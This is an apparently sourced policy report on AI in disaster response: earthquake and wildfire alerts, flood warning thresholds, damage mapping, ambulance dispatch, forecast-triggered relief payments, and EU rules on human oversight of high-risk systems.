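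People make mistakes when they send alerts too. In October 2023, phones around the Bay Area sounded an earthquake alert at 3:19 in the morning, seven hours before a planned drill. USGS blamed a time-zone mix-up, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). Someone had probably entered 10:19 in Coordinated Universal Time, which was seven hours ahead of California that month. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An agency that sends warnings by hand therefore also needs safeguards, such as a cancellation message ready to send and, when there is time, a second person's approval.

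### How Google's alerts failed in Türkiye

Google's Android earthquake alert system uses phones as sensors. When a phone lying still detects the first waves, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and sends alerts. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two alert levels, a quieter notice for light shaking and a "TakeAction" alert that takes over the screen and plays a loud sound.

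When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the magazine Geographical. The earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. The system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, along with half a million quieter ones, IntelliNews' *Google early warning app in 2023 failed to notify 10mn* reports. Engineers later changed the algorithm, and the revised version generated alerts for 10 million people in a simulation of the same earthquake. The system had originally failed partly because it examined too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*.

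Phones could have provided a better warning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the Earthquake Network, an app people must install themselves, gave some users almost a minute's notice of the same earthquake.

Nobody at Google could have corrected the estimate in the seconds available. Engineers needed to find the fault before launch, by simulating very large earthquakes as they did afterwards. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had performed well and did not publish an account of the failure until 2025, whereas USGS explained its false alert within six weeks.

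Only three of the system's 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two, and the third followed a mass notification that made many phones vibrate. But the alerts in Türkiye were too weak and reached too few people, and a count of false alarms doesn't measure either failure. An average error can also hide such failures. Stogaitis reports that the typical error in the first magnitude estimate has halved to 0.25, but most earthquakes are small, so the average is a poor guide to the error for huge ones.

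Later results are better. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system alerted more than 16 million people during a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025, with 99% precision and 90% true positives. This suggests it still missed about one in ten of the people it should have reached.

WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026) reports that Venezuela has no national warning system and that some people's only warning of the magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 earthquakes in June 2026 came from Google. Screenshots in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an estimated magnitude of 6.2. That may have been an early estimate that the system later raised, but Google should explain it, given how the system performed in Türkiye.

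*Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google expanded its earthquake alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026. In countries without their own warning system, a company now decides when people get a warning. Governments that rely on Google should at least ask to see its alert thresholds and its results for large earthquakes.

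### Wildfires: minutes to check

California's camera network, ALERTCalifornia, leaves time for someone to confirm an alert. Each of its more than 1,200 cameras turns a full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photos. AI software checks the photos for smoke. When it finds possible smoke, it alerts staff at a command centre, who look at the pictures and decide whether to send firefighters. GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* describes an alert at 2:33 one July morning about a fire near Auburn that nobody had reported. Staff confirmed it and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square.

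In 2024 there were 7,553 wildfires in the territory of Cal Fire, the state fire agency. The cameras detected 1,668 of them (22%), including 636 before anyone had called 911, so they gave the first warning of about one fire in 12. Many of the other fires were probably out of sight, since the cameras can't see through mountains or into deep canyons. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculates that perfect cameras with a range of 10 kilometres could have seen at most half of a set of 817 fires that year, and at most 93% with a range of 32 kilometres. Staff who only check alerts won't find the fires the cameras miss, so Cal Fire still needs people to call 911.

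The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret because a senior Cal Fire official has given two different ones. In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), the official says the cameras found 915 fires before the public did. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, the official says the system flagged 3,600 fires, over half of them before any 911 call, which would be more than 1,800. The two figures may cover different areas or define a detection differently. Neither covers false alerts, so they don't show how much work staff do for each real fire.

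EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reported on a trial of a similar system made by the company Pano AI. The system detected 60% of test fires within four minutes of visible smoke and 85% within ten. Its false positive rate fell from about 1.6% to 0.37% during the trial. If that rate is a share of camera rotations, at one a minute, each camera would still raise about five false alarms a day, and a hundred cameras would raise over 500. Pano AI has a person review every alert before passing it on, which makes sense given that the AI has mistaken a snow blower for smoke.

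Some images are hard for people to judge too. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes false alarms in which the software marked a small spot near the horizon and even the researchers couldn't tell whether it was distant smoke. An operator can zoom in, try another camera or wait two minutes for the next picture. If the spot is still unclear, the agency needs a rule for what to do based on the weather. On a hot, windy day, sending a crew would be sensible. If nobody opens an alert within a few minutes, the system should pass it to a dispatcher, or one distracted operator could cancel out the benefit of early detection.

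The same study shows why an agency should check which kinds of fire a threshold catches. The researchers aimed to detect 95% of all images with fire or smoke. They detected more than 99% of images with both, but only about 91–92% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. A higher overall target would catch more smoke-only images, but very high targets caused many false alarms.

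After a fire is confirmed, people still have to decide whether to send help and whether to consider evacuation, as Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026).

### Floods and storms: hours or days to weigh the forecast

Forecasters have time to disagree with an AI forecast. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, reports that AI forecasts match or beat conventional physics-based ones for some events and take far less time to produce. AI forecasts do best with frequent hazards in places with many sensors, such as European winter storms. They are less reliable in unprecedented extremes, when a wrong forecast may do the most harm.

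The US weather service put a global AI model into operation in December 2025 and kept its physics-based one. At launch, the AI model was better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones several days ahead but worse at predicting their strength. A forecaster who knows this can rely on the AI model more for a storm's path than for its strength. These results don't measure how many warnings would be missed or false, which also depends on what forecasters and officials do with the forecast.

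In a flood, a forecaster might first compare the rain forecasts from AI and physics-based models with each other and with radar and river gauges. Hydrologists would then estimate how high the river will rise and who lives in its path. Local knowledge can matter a great deal here, because a model's data may not show that a levee is under repair or that a new estate stands on the flood plain. SAPEA warns that models of a disaster's impact can fail when such data are out of date. Finally, a civil protection official would decide whether to tell people to leave.

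Forecasters can learn from their overrides more easily than benefits officers can, because a flood is visible whether or not anyone predicted it, while an undetected fraud may stay hidden forever. A weather service should therefore save both the AI's forecast and the one the forecaster issued, and compare their accuracy at the end of the season. If overrides make forecasts of ordinary storms worse, forecasters should override the AI less often. Extreme storms will be too rare to judge overrides this way, so forecasters should keep the power to override the AI for them.

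### How likely must a flood be?

A forecaster can estimate that a river has a 5% chance of flooding a town tomorrow. Whether 5% is enough to evacuate the town depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a needless evacuation costs 1 unit and a missed flood costs 50, and *p* is the probability of a flood, the expected cost of staying is 50*p* and that of leaving needlessly is 1 − *p*. Leaving is the better choice when

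50*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

The 50 is how much more harm people suffer if the flood catches them than if they had evacuated. A different ratio gives a different threshold.

| Cost of a missed flood, compared with a needless evacuation | Evacuate when the chance of a flood exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |

Two officials can accept the same 5% forecast of a flood and still have reason to make different decisions. One who thinks a missed flood is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation should let people stay, while one who thinks it is 50 times as bad should tell them to go.

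At a ratio of 50, most warnings should turn out to be unnecessary. Out of 100 days with a 5% forecast, about five will bring a flood. Evacuating every time leads to a loss of 95 units from needless evacuations, while never evacuating leads to a loss of 250. The town is therefore much better off evacuating every time, although residents may doubt this after repeated false alarms.

Meteorology alone can't determine the threshold of 50, which also depends on how many people might drown, what they would lose by leaving and who would pay for it. Moving frail patients can kill some of them, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for a hospital than for the houses around it. Free buses and compensation for lost wages make a false alarm easier for residents to bear, but someone has to pay for them. These are political choices, so an elected official, or someone who answers to one, should make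 them and publish the reasons before the flood season. An official who chooses during the storm may think too much about which mistake newspapers would criticize. The same applies to the triggers for releasing relief money.

A 2% threshold also works only if floods follow 2% of the forecasts that give a 2% chance, which is hard to check. Even if the forecasts are right, there is a 13% chance that no flood will follow any of 100 such forecasts. An AI model could be badly wrong about rare floods for years without anyone being able to prove it. Other models and old flood records can help forecasters notice errors. Forecasters who are still unsure should tell the official so instead of giving a single precise figure.

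### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

People sometimes ignore warnings after false alarms, though it depends on what the warning asks of them. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. According to SAPEA, contact-tracing apps often wrongly told people during the COVID-19 pandemic that they had been exposed, which led some to stop using the apps.

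Google's earthquake survey looks more encouraging. Stogaitis reports that 79% of respondents who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. But people who answer a survey may be more enthusiastic than those who don't, and getting under a table takes less effort than leaving home for the night. Finding one alert helpful also doesn't show that someone would keep responding to repeated alerts.

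The best threshold for issuing a warning can change when fewer people comply with warnings. Suppose that over many years a town gets 100 forecasts with a 3% chance of flooding and ten with a 40% chance. It can expect three floods from the first group and four from the second. A missed flood is again 50 times as bad as a needless evacuation.

| | Warn at 3% and 40% | Warn only at 40% |
|---|---|---|
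| Needless evacuations | 103 | 6 |
| Floods without a warning | 0 | 3 |
| Total cost if everyone obeys | 103 | 156 |
| Total cost if frequent warnings reduce compliance to 70% | 177 | 156 |

If everyone obeys, the town should warn at 3%, as the simple calculation recommends. But if frequent false alarms lead only 70% of people to leave, some will be at home even during the four more predictable floods, and the town would do better to warn less often. The two policies cost the same when about 79% of people obey the frequent warnings. Officials should therefore find out after each evacuation how many people left and why the others stayed.

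They can also give warnings that ask people to do something short of evacuating. SAPEA recommends research into graded advice, and favours cheap measures that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. At 3% the town could ask people to move their cars, pack a bag and check on elderly neighbours, and open a shelter for anyone who wants to leave early. It could order an evacuation only at 40%. In the three less predictable floods, this would protect people less well than a full evacuation but better than no warning, and it would try their patience less than evacuating at 3%.

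## Who should decide where rescuers and relief money go?

Officials should decide before a disaster who gets help first, while there is still time to argue about it. Once the disaster starts, software can map damage, rank patients and release money faster than people can. But people at the scene should be able to correct its output quickly when they have information it lacks, for example that a clinic with an intact roof has collapsed inside.

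### What AI does well after a disaster

SAPEA's review found that AI does best at standardised tasks with a lot of data. After a disaster, these are mainly finding damage in satellite and drone pictures and searching social media posts for signs of what people need. Even when AI reads the pictures perfectly, they can show how far a flood has spread but not how many people are trapped without clean water.

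The review advises against relying on AI in crises unlike any in its training data, in places where the data leave out important local circumstances, and for moral trade-offs, such as whether to send the only helicopter to a hospital or to a cut-off village. Models can also be overconfident when the data differ from their training data, so a high confidence score is least reliable in an unusual crisis.

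In one of SAPEA's examples, researchers used the same data to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability in two ways. One method combined the indicators according to a theory of what makes people vulnerable, and the other relied on statistical patterns in the data. Many communes ranked among the most vulnerable by the first method were among the least vulnerable by the second. Vulnerability can't be observed directly, so no inspection can settle which ranking is right, and an official who chooses the method is also choosing which communes get relief money.

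The review is a sensible guide to types of task but weak evidence about any particular system. A small group of experts wrote it in under six months, instead of the usual nine to 12, and chose not to assess individual tools. They found little research on language models in crises, and none on how much human control different uses need.

### Damage maps and the buildings under cloud

After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, Microsoft researchers mapped the damage with a tool described in *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026). An analyst marks some damaged and intact buildings on a new satellite picture, and the software learns from these marks to classify the rest. A round of marking, training and checking takes one or two hours. The analyst starts afresh for each disaster because models trained on earlier disasters are less accurate on new ones.

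| Area | Buildings hidden by cloud | Share of damaged buildings found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 65,000 of 110,000 | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay | 17,000 of 61,000 | 86% | 71% |
| St Elizabeth (aerial photographs) | No figure given | 76% | 91% |

The accuracy figures apply only to buildings visible in the pictures. In Black River, cloud hid 59% of the buildings, so even a perfect system could not have assessed most of them. The tool correctly marks these buildings as unknown, but a hurried official could still mistake a blank patch on the map for an undamaged area. A relief agency should decide beforehand how to check such patches. It could use radar, which works through cloud, send a plane to fly below the cloud, or telephone residents.

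The people who checked the maps judged whether a sample of buildings was damaged by looking at the same images, so the 96% measures the software's agreement with a human reader. Neither can detect a collapsed floor under an intact roof. Robinson and colleagues have one result from a check on the ground, after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The approach found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it marked as damaged actually were.

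Two maps of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, one made by Microsoft and one by Google, did much worse in an outside check. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, compared them with the condition of 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Each map found three of the seven facilities that were seriously damaged.

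| | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's map | Found by Google's map | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3 | 3 | 2 | Satellite pictures |
| Dialysis centres | 4 | 0 | 1 | Reports from the Turkish Nephrological Institute |

Both maps did well where the researchers had also relied on satellite pictures, but badly where they had reports from the ground. This could be chance, since there were only seven buildings, and dialysis centres may be harder to spot than hospitals. Still, the difference is a reason to be wary of accuracy figures based only on images. The researchers also found six buildings that looked completely destroyed, and so most needed rescuers, but that at least one map had not marked as damaged.

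The maps were better at finding badly hit neighbourhoods. When Ramachandran and colleagues counted a facility as probably damaged if many buildings around it were, Microsoft's map correctly flagged five of the seven damaged facilities. It also wrongly flagged 13% of the undamaged ones, up from 6%.

An agency can therefore use a damage map to choose where to send teams first, but it shouldn't refuse a family help because the map shows their house as intact. The number of damaged buildings also depends on the definition of damage, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) finds that researchers define it inconsistently. If one map includes houses with minor damage and another leaves them out, a government that uses a map to decide who gets relief money will pay different people depending on which one it uses.

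### Which patient gets the ambulance

A dispatcher with one free ambulance and several waiting patients has to choose between them without examining them. EU law classes software that sets priorities for dispatching ambulances as high-risk, but researchers have rarely tested such software in real use. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found five studies of dispatch support, only one of them a randomised trial.

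*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in two Swedish regions. The trial covered 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. On about half, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen showed which patient had the highest risk score. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had assessed the patients, and could send the ambulance to a different patient.

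With the score, the ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, based on vital signs that crews measured later. Without it, the ambulance did so 62.5% of the time, and choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The score therefore led to about one more correct choice in every 17. The median time from selecting the patients on the screen to sending the ambulance was 202 seconds without the score and 96 with it, which still left time for a person to override the ranking.

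Dispatchers sent the ambulance to someone other than the top-ranked patient in 19% of cases, and these overrides seem to have done more harm than good. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the model's ranking would have raised accuracy to 72.2%. The screen showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model was right more often when its confidence was high (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed it about equally often either way. If they had followed every high-confidence ranking and used their own judgement for the rest, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost the same as if they had always followed the model.

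The improvement was barely statistically significant, and the researchers say that rerunning the method they used to fill in missing data could make the result significant or not. The trial left out the most urgent patients. Before asking for a ranking, dispatchers also removed cases where something besides the patient's medical condition mattered, such as when a patient was outdoors and might freeze, or already had medical staff with them. The trial therefore compares the model with dispatchers only after dispatchers had removed some cases where the model might have missed relevant facts.

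### Who receives relief payments

Togo's Novissi programme is the best-known early case of a government using AI to choose who gets relief money. It began in April 2020 by paying informal workers who had lost income in the pandemic. To reach poor people in the countryside, the government later worked with the charity GiveDirectly and used a model that estimated people's poverty from their mobile phone records. Emily Aiken and colleagues, who worked on the model, reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by area, the government's other option. It excluded 9–35% more than selection from a full register of households' circumstances would have, but Togo had no such register.

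Even the best of these results leaves out many poor people. If choosing by area had missed 500 of every 1,000, the model would have missed between 395 and 480. People applied by phone, using a voter card, so someone without a phone or a voter card could not easily apply. People the model wrongly rejected would also have found it hard to challenge their scores, since few people can explain how their calls and texts relate to their income. A useful appeal would let them prove their need in another way, such as through a visit from a local official, and the programme would need to reserve some money for people added late.

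In 2025, Nigeria paid people in Adamawa State ahead of expected floods. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025) reports that the scheme released $7 million on 8 September, and that the World Food Programme delivered cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours. In all, about 350,000 people received help, including over 140,000 who got cash. These figures don't measure how much harm the scheme prevented.

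In November the government and aid agencies met for three days to review what had happened. They found that some of the people most at risk, such as disabled people and children separated from their families, might be missing from the social registries. They recommended adding these people, agreeing on one way to check who was eligible, and setting up a central channel for feedback from communities. People missing from the registries could also use that channel to ask to be added, provided that whoever answers can add them before the money runs out.

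### Money released by a forecast

The government and its partners approved the scheme in July, with payments triggered by flood forecasts from a European system and from Google, so nobody had to decide in September whether the danger in Adamawa was serious enough to justify paying.

Such triggers are designed to remove human choice during the crisis, because officials might otherwise wait too long for certainty, donors might haggle over who pays, and politicians might favour their own districts. People can have those arguments months earlier, when they don't yet know whose district will flood, and can review the threshold after the crisis.

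Choosing the threshold means balancing confidence in the forecast against time to act, as Thompson and Gibbins (2026) explain in *Managing basis risks effectively*. If handing out cash takes three days but the forecast becomes reliable only two days ahead, there isn't enough time to act on a reliable forecast. The agency can pay faster, wait for forecasting to improve, or act on a less certain forecast. If the threshold is 75% and the forecast probabilities are accurate, one activation in four will not be followed by a flood. Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people in the field and interviewed six, and heard repeatedly that such a result is hard to explain to others.

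One needless payment made on a 75% flood forecast is therefore no reason to change the trigger. But if a review of many payments made at that probability finds that only half came before real floods, someone should fix the model.

### Does paying early help?

The best test comes from Nepal and Bangladesh. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned villages to receive the same sum either around the time of a flood or a month or more later. In Nepal, the flood forecast passed the trigger level on 8 October 2022, the water peaked the next day, and the first households received about $115 each on 11 October. The comparison group waited about a month and a half for the money.

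Across both countries, households paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet a few weeks after the flood, and they were less depressed. These differences disappeared once the other group had received its money. Early payment therefore brought relief sooner, and the families were no worse off later. This is better evidence than most because, as Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) point out in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, earlier studies usually compared early cash with no cash at all. That comparison can't show whether money helps more when it comes early.

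A study from Bangladesh suggests that cash can help more if it arrives well before a flood. In *The importance of being early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied payments to households that a model predicted would suffer extreme flooding five days later. Recipients lost fewer assets and were still better off three months after the flood.

Delaying evacuations and shelter plausibly leads to deaths, but the trial in Nepal and Bangladesh measured food and wellbeing, not deaths. It also didn't test the main risk of acting on a forecast, paying the wrong people, because the researchers chose both groups before the flood. Christian and colleagues give two dates for the Bangladesh trigger, 18 June and 4 July 2024. Payments began on 4 July, so they started either 16 days after the trigger or on the same day. An agency that wants to know how quickly it pays after a trigger should log when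 the forecast passes the threshold.

### Jamaica's two hurricanes

In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl caused about $200 million in losses in Jamaica, or 1.1% of GDP, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Hurricane Beryl*. The government had a $150 million catastrophe bond, which works like insurance. Investors put up the money and lose it if a storm meets set conditions. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reports that the bond paid nothing, even though the government declared the whole island a disaster area.

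The bond's payout depended on air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, rather than on damage. Its terms divided the area around Jamaica into boxes, each with a threshold that the pressure had to reach or fall below. According to the trade publication Artemis, Beryl crossed two boxes with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, but its pressure stayed above both. The trigger therefore worked as written, but it failed to provide the government with money for repairs.

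Melissa did meet the conditions. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the storm's path and pressure, and the World Bank (2025) announced a full payout on 7 November, ten days after landfall. Using an outside firm makes sense because the government gains from a payout and the investors lose. Jamaica received the $150 million on 1 December, more than a month after the storm, according to a later World Bank (2025) account. It had already received nearly $92 million from a regional insurance scheme. The United Nations was much faster with a smaller sum. It released $4 million for Haiti within hours, based on early forecasts of the same hurricane, according to OCHA's *How acting early helped people prepare for Hurricane Melissa*.

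Jamaica could have bought a bond that pays out for weaker storms, but it would have cost more. The terms of its new $200 million bond, set out in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), show roughly how expensive this kind of cover is. Investors receive a margin of 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million, while the average expected payout is about $5 million a year. The chance of any payout over the bond's four hurricane seasons is roughly one in seven. A government could reasonably choose to insure only against the worst storms, but it should tell the public so before a storm like Beryl arrives.

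It also needs money that doesn't depend on the trigger. Jamaica has a prearranged credit line of up to $84 million, which the government asked to use after Melissa. Officials can draw on such a credit line when a storm does a lot of damage but its air pressure doesn't meet the trigger.

### Is it too late for people to step in?

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, argues that people expect too much of human intervention during a crisis. Someone who steps in at the last moment is often too slow, and may share the system's biases and gaps in information. If dispatch software keeps sending police to minority neighbourhoods, asking staff to second-guess each recommendation doesn't fix the training data or the definition of risk that causes the problem. Santoro would correct both before launch and hold people accountable for their design choices. Designers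 would also build in the cues that experienced responders rely on, such as how a suspicious van is driven. Managers would still monitor the results.

The Swedish trial supports this argument, since dispatchers had plenty of time to override the score and seem to have made the results worse. Relief triggers are based on the same idea, and the Nepal trial shows that a trigger can deliver money within days.

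But designers can only build in what they know beforehand, and a disaster changes the facts. For this reason, Microsoft's damage maps depend on an analyst who marks buildings on pictures taken after the disaster. In Türkiye, the nephrological institute knew about damaged dialysis centres that the maps had missed. The researchers compared the maps with the institute's list only afterwards, so the comparison didn't redirect any aid, but an agency with the list could have sent dialysis patients elsewhere. The hotline workers in Allegheny County who resisted wrong risk scores also had information of their own.

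Designers should often collect such knowledge earlier, as Santoro could reply. Burakowski describes a drought coordinator in Samburu, Kenya, who asks planners to include traditional knowledge in their triggers. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre reports that aid workers in South Sudan redesigned their triggers in response to worsening floods, displacement and cholera. Ambulance software could ask whether a patient is outdoors, but designers can't write questions in advance for every event, such as a bridge collapsing that morning.

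People should therefore step in mainly when they have information the model lacks. A dispatcher who knows that a patient is lying in the snow should override the ranking at once, but one who only has a different hunch based on the same notes should probably follow it, at least when the model's confidence is high. Dispatchers could enter a brief reason for each override, which would take seconds, and designers could later update the software to account for the reasons that recur.

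For relief money, it would make sense to let officials override a trigger in only one direction. They could pay from a reserve when the trigger misses real damage, but they couldn't block a payment it had released. This would have helped after Beryl without bringing back the delays that triggers are meant to prevent. A government could still use the reserve to reward its supporters, so it should have to publish who received the money and why. The same rule wouldn't work for ambulances, because sending one to a patient takes it away from someone else.

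## What does the law require?

In most countries the law lets people challenge a serious automated decision, but it rarely specifies how carefully an official must check one. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. They won't apply to new systems for benefits or ambulance dispatch until December 2027, or to most existing ones until August 2030. For now, a European who loses a benefit because of a high risk score must rely mainly on data protection law and the ordinary right of appeal.

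### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, most of which it lists in Annex III. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the two entries most relevant here. One covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The other covers systems used to classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them.

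The first entry still applies when an official makes the final decision. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a case handler takes over. The software is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't exempt them.

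Some systems are exempt because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples include a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It is exempt partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, so the exemption depends on staff still doing much of the reading that the summary was meant to save.

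The classification of disaster software depends on how closely it is tied to sending help, as three of the Commission's examples show.

| What the system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Outside the emergency entry |
| Helps plan where to place firefighters before a likely emergency, with analysts and a commander confirming the plan | Exempt as preparatory work |
| Predicts a wildfire's course and clearly recommends where to send staff, or sends them automatically | High-risk |

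The last two are hard to tell apart. In the second example, human confirmation helps exempt the system, although a case handler's review did not exempt the fraud software. If Alberta were in the EU, its wildfire forecasts could be classed with either one.

Annex III has no entry for procurement, so a system like Brazil's ALICE, which analyses tenders, would almost certainly not be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, software that detects suspicious patterns of transactions is outside the law enforcement entries unless it also uses personal data to profile individuals. A system that helped prosecutors score named officials for signs of bribery would therefore probably be high-risk. The same system in a ministry's audit office might not be, because those entries cover law enforcement authorities and bodies acting for them.

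EU procurement law requires a public buyer to give losing bidders reasons for its decision and, for larger contracts, usually to wait at least ten days before signing so that they can object. Benefit claimants may have no such waiting period before their payments stop.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. For this reason, it would probably not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS, despite the harm they did.

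The Commission's examples accompany draft guidelines from May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

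### What Articles 14, 26 and 27 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement may not achieve much, since professionals in the Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory system despite a warning.

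Article 14 bars an agency from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for other types of system, so one official can decide to stop someone's benefit.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides would probably not meet this requirement. The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk to their rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier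 and the regulator.

The agency must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many benefit disputes, such as Grant Bauserman's in Michigan, which lasted almost ten months.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (Springlex, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*). The assessment must describe who could be harmed and how, how human oversight will work, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The agency then notifies the regulator of the results. This requirement is weaker than Ben Green's proposal that an agency should produce evidence that its planned oversight works, since an agency can describe a review procedure accurately without knowing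 whether it catches any errors.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all three articles when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to take effect. It attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. The timetable for the benefits and dispatch systems in Annex III is now as follows.

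| System | When the three articles apply |
|---|---|
| New type of system introduced from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after that date | When the design changes |
| Older system for public authorities, with no such change | By 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to systems introduced during another 16 months. An agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. Eligibility depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market or went into use, so a city could buy an unchanged copy of an older system in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

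The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the assessment under Article 27.

It also weakened a training duty that already applies. Agencies previously had to try to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

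Another change could improve oversight by allowing agencies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias in their systems. An agency needs to know which claimants belong to an ethnic minority to check whether its model wrongly flags them more often. But the new rule doesn't require such tests, so an agency that doesn't want to find bias can decline to run them.

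### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A benefits agency would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law, and that law must include safeguards for the people affected. Germany's social code, for example, allows fully automated decisions when nothing about the case requires an official to handle it.

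In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. The lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, so the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

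The ruling was about a score passed from one organisation to another, so its reasoning fits a benefits agency that gets its scores from a supplier or another department. It probably also fits an agency that calculates the score itself, although in that case a court could more simply ask whether the official made any real contribution to the decision.

The court didn't say how often decisions must match a score to show that someone draws strongly on it. As with the Polish clerks' rare overrides, a high rate of agreement is a reason to ask how officials reached their decisions, but it doesn't prove by itself that they drew strongly on the score.

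A second ruling, in a 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach a decision that falls under Article 22. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If a firm says the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which decides what the person may see.

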